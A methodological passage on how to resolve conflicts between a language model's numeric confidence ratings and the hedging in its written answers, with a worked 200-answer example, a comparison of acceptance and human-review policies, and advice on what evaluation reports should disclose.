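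*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) argues that a signal used to decide which answers to accept should lower the error rate among accepted answers without rejecting too many, and that correlation with correctness is not enough. The invented example below applies this test to conflicts between a model's written reasoning and its numeric ratings.

A model gives 200 answers, of which 160 are right. It assigns a confidence of 90% or more to 150 of the 200, and 126 of those 150 (84%) are right. Without seeing the confidence figures, human raters sort the answers' wording into firm and doubtful.

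| Stated number | Wording | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Firm | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| 90% or more | Doubtful | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Below 90% | Firm | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Below 90% | Doubtful | 30 | 18 | 12 |

Among the 150 answers with high numbers, 90% of the 120 firm ones are right, compared with 60% of the 30 doubtful ones. Suppose the firm answers are accepted and the doubtful ones go to a reviewer. The reviewer then checks 18 right answers and catches 12 errors. Checking 30 of the 150 at random would catch about five.

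The reviewer makes 30 checks to catch 12 errors, or 2.5 checks per error, so the extra checks are worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than the effort of 2.5 checks. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error.

Thirty cases are also a small sample. The 95% interval for the accuracy of the doubtful answers runs from about 42% to 75%, compared with 83% to 94% for the firm ones. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but the 60% is only a rough estimate.

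### What to do about a conflict

Different policies would handle these 200 answers as follows.

| Policy | Accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Sent to review | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Trust the number | 150 | 84% | 50 | 16 |
| Trust the words | 140 | 89% | 60 | 24 |
| Accept only if both are confident | 120 | 90% | 80 | 28 |

It makes sense to trust the number when graded answers show that it ranks them better than the hedges do, or when the hedges are mostly politeness or boilerplate, and to trust the words when the model gives nearly every answer the same number. Neither is a safe default. Wang and Zhang tested four models on three sets of open-ended questions and found an average AUROC of 0.72 for stated numbers and 0.70 for hedges converted to numbers. The numbers were also slightly better calibrated, unlike in the comparisons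 by Terranova, Tao and their colleagues.

Taking the lower of the two confidence values suits cases where errors are serious and answers are easy to check. It has the same effect as accepting an answer only if both values are high. But it also biases the estimated probability downward. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the numeric rating and the written reasoning each indicate 70% or 90% confidence, independently and equally often. On average, the lower value is 75%, while the mean of the two is 80%. This bias can improve the calibration of an overconfident model and worsen that of a well-calibrated one. Averaging also has some support from research on people. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Litvinova and colleagues in which averaging two confidence ratings from the same person improved accuracy more than using the higher rating did.

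Adding standardised scores, as *SELFDOUBT* does, works for ranking answers to check when nobody knows which signal is better, but it doesn't produce a probability. It can also go wrong when a signal hardly varies. If a model rates 99 answers at 100% and one at 95%, the 95% rating is almost ten standard deviations below the average, and no hedging in the written reasoning could outweigh it. Designers should check each signal's spread before standardising it.

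Resampling collects new evidence instead of choosing between the two existing signals. When Wang and Zhang asked each question five times and combined the confidence values, AUROC rose to 0.81 for the numbers and 0.79 for the hedges, a gain of about nine points that is much larger than the difference between numbers and words. This requires five times as many calls, but a developer could resample only the answers where the two signals conflict. Resampling can also make good calibration worse. On a set of questions where GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time, it raised the ECE of the model's numbers from 0.01 to 0.11, probably because a few inconsistent answers lowered the combined confidence. Resampling also can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

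Sending conflicts to a person works best when the person can look up the answer and the conflicts are rare enough to check. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses a similar rule in content moderation. A message goes to human review if the system treats its plain English version differently from its mixed-language version.

Without an answer key, the designers can't fill in the columns for right and wrong answers, so they don't know which policy is best. A cautious starting point is to resample the conflicts and send a person those where the samples disagree or where an error would have serious consequences. Each check adds a marked answer, and after a few hundred the designers can compare the policies directly. The person should also check a random sample of the answers on which both signals were confident. In the example, 12 of the 40 errors are among these confident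 answers, and a team that reviewed only conflicts would miss them.

A forecast can be checked once the event happens or fails to happen, but no later event will show whether a model rated its own wellbeing correctly. For wellbeing ratings, it is therefore sensible to report both the rating and the written reasoning and leave any conflict between them unresolved.

### What a report should disclose

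Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that used 15 methods to compare stated confidence with other signals. For four of these methods, the studies didn't fully specify the prompt or where the researchers measured the other signal. Code was available for seven. A report should therefore print every prompt in full, including system prompts and the text around the answer, and give the model version and sampling settings.

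A report of the evaluation should also state how software extracts the answer and the number from the model's text. The extraction rules can affect which data are kept. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence from 0 to 100, they kept only replies containing the label "Probability:". Llama 3 8B often left it out, so only 26% of its usable replies remained, compared with at least 99% for each of the other models. The report should also state how refusals are scored, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a refusal received a high score or a low one. The decisiveness prompt that Tao and colleagues tested gives a refusal a score of 1.0, the same as a completely firm answer, but they counted "I don't know" as zero when they calculated AUROC.

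The distributions of both outputs belong in the report because averages can hide how little a signal varies. An average of 90% could mean the model always wrote 90%, or it wrote 100% half the time and 80% the other half. Counting each stated value, each common hedge, and the answers with no hedge is enough to tell such cases apart.

An evaluation should report the mismatch rate separately for each direction. In the example, 15% of the answers combine a high number with doubtful wording and 10% combine a low number with firm wording, so the overall mismatch rate is 25%. Answers in the first group are right 60% of the time and those in the second 80%, but a reader who saw only the overall rate would not know which kind of mismatch more often comes with a wrong answer.

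Finally, the report should print some examples in full, each with the question, the model's answer, the hedge, the number and the correct answer. The researchers should draw them at random from each direction of mismatch, since the most striking cases are rarely typical. They should also include a few wrong answers where the words and the number were both confident, because a check for mismatches would miss those.
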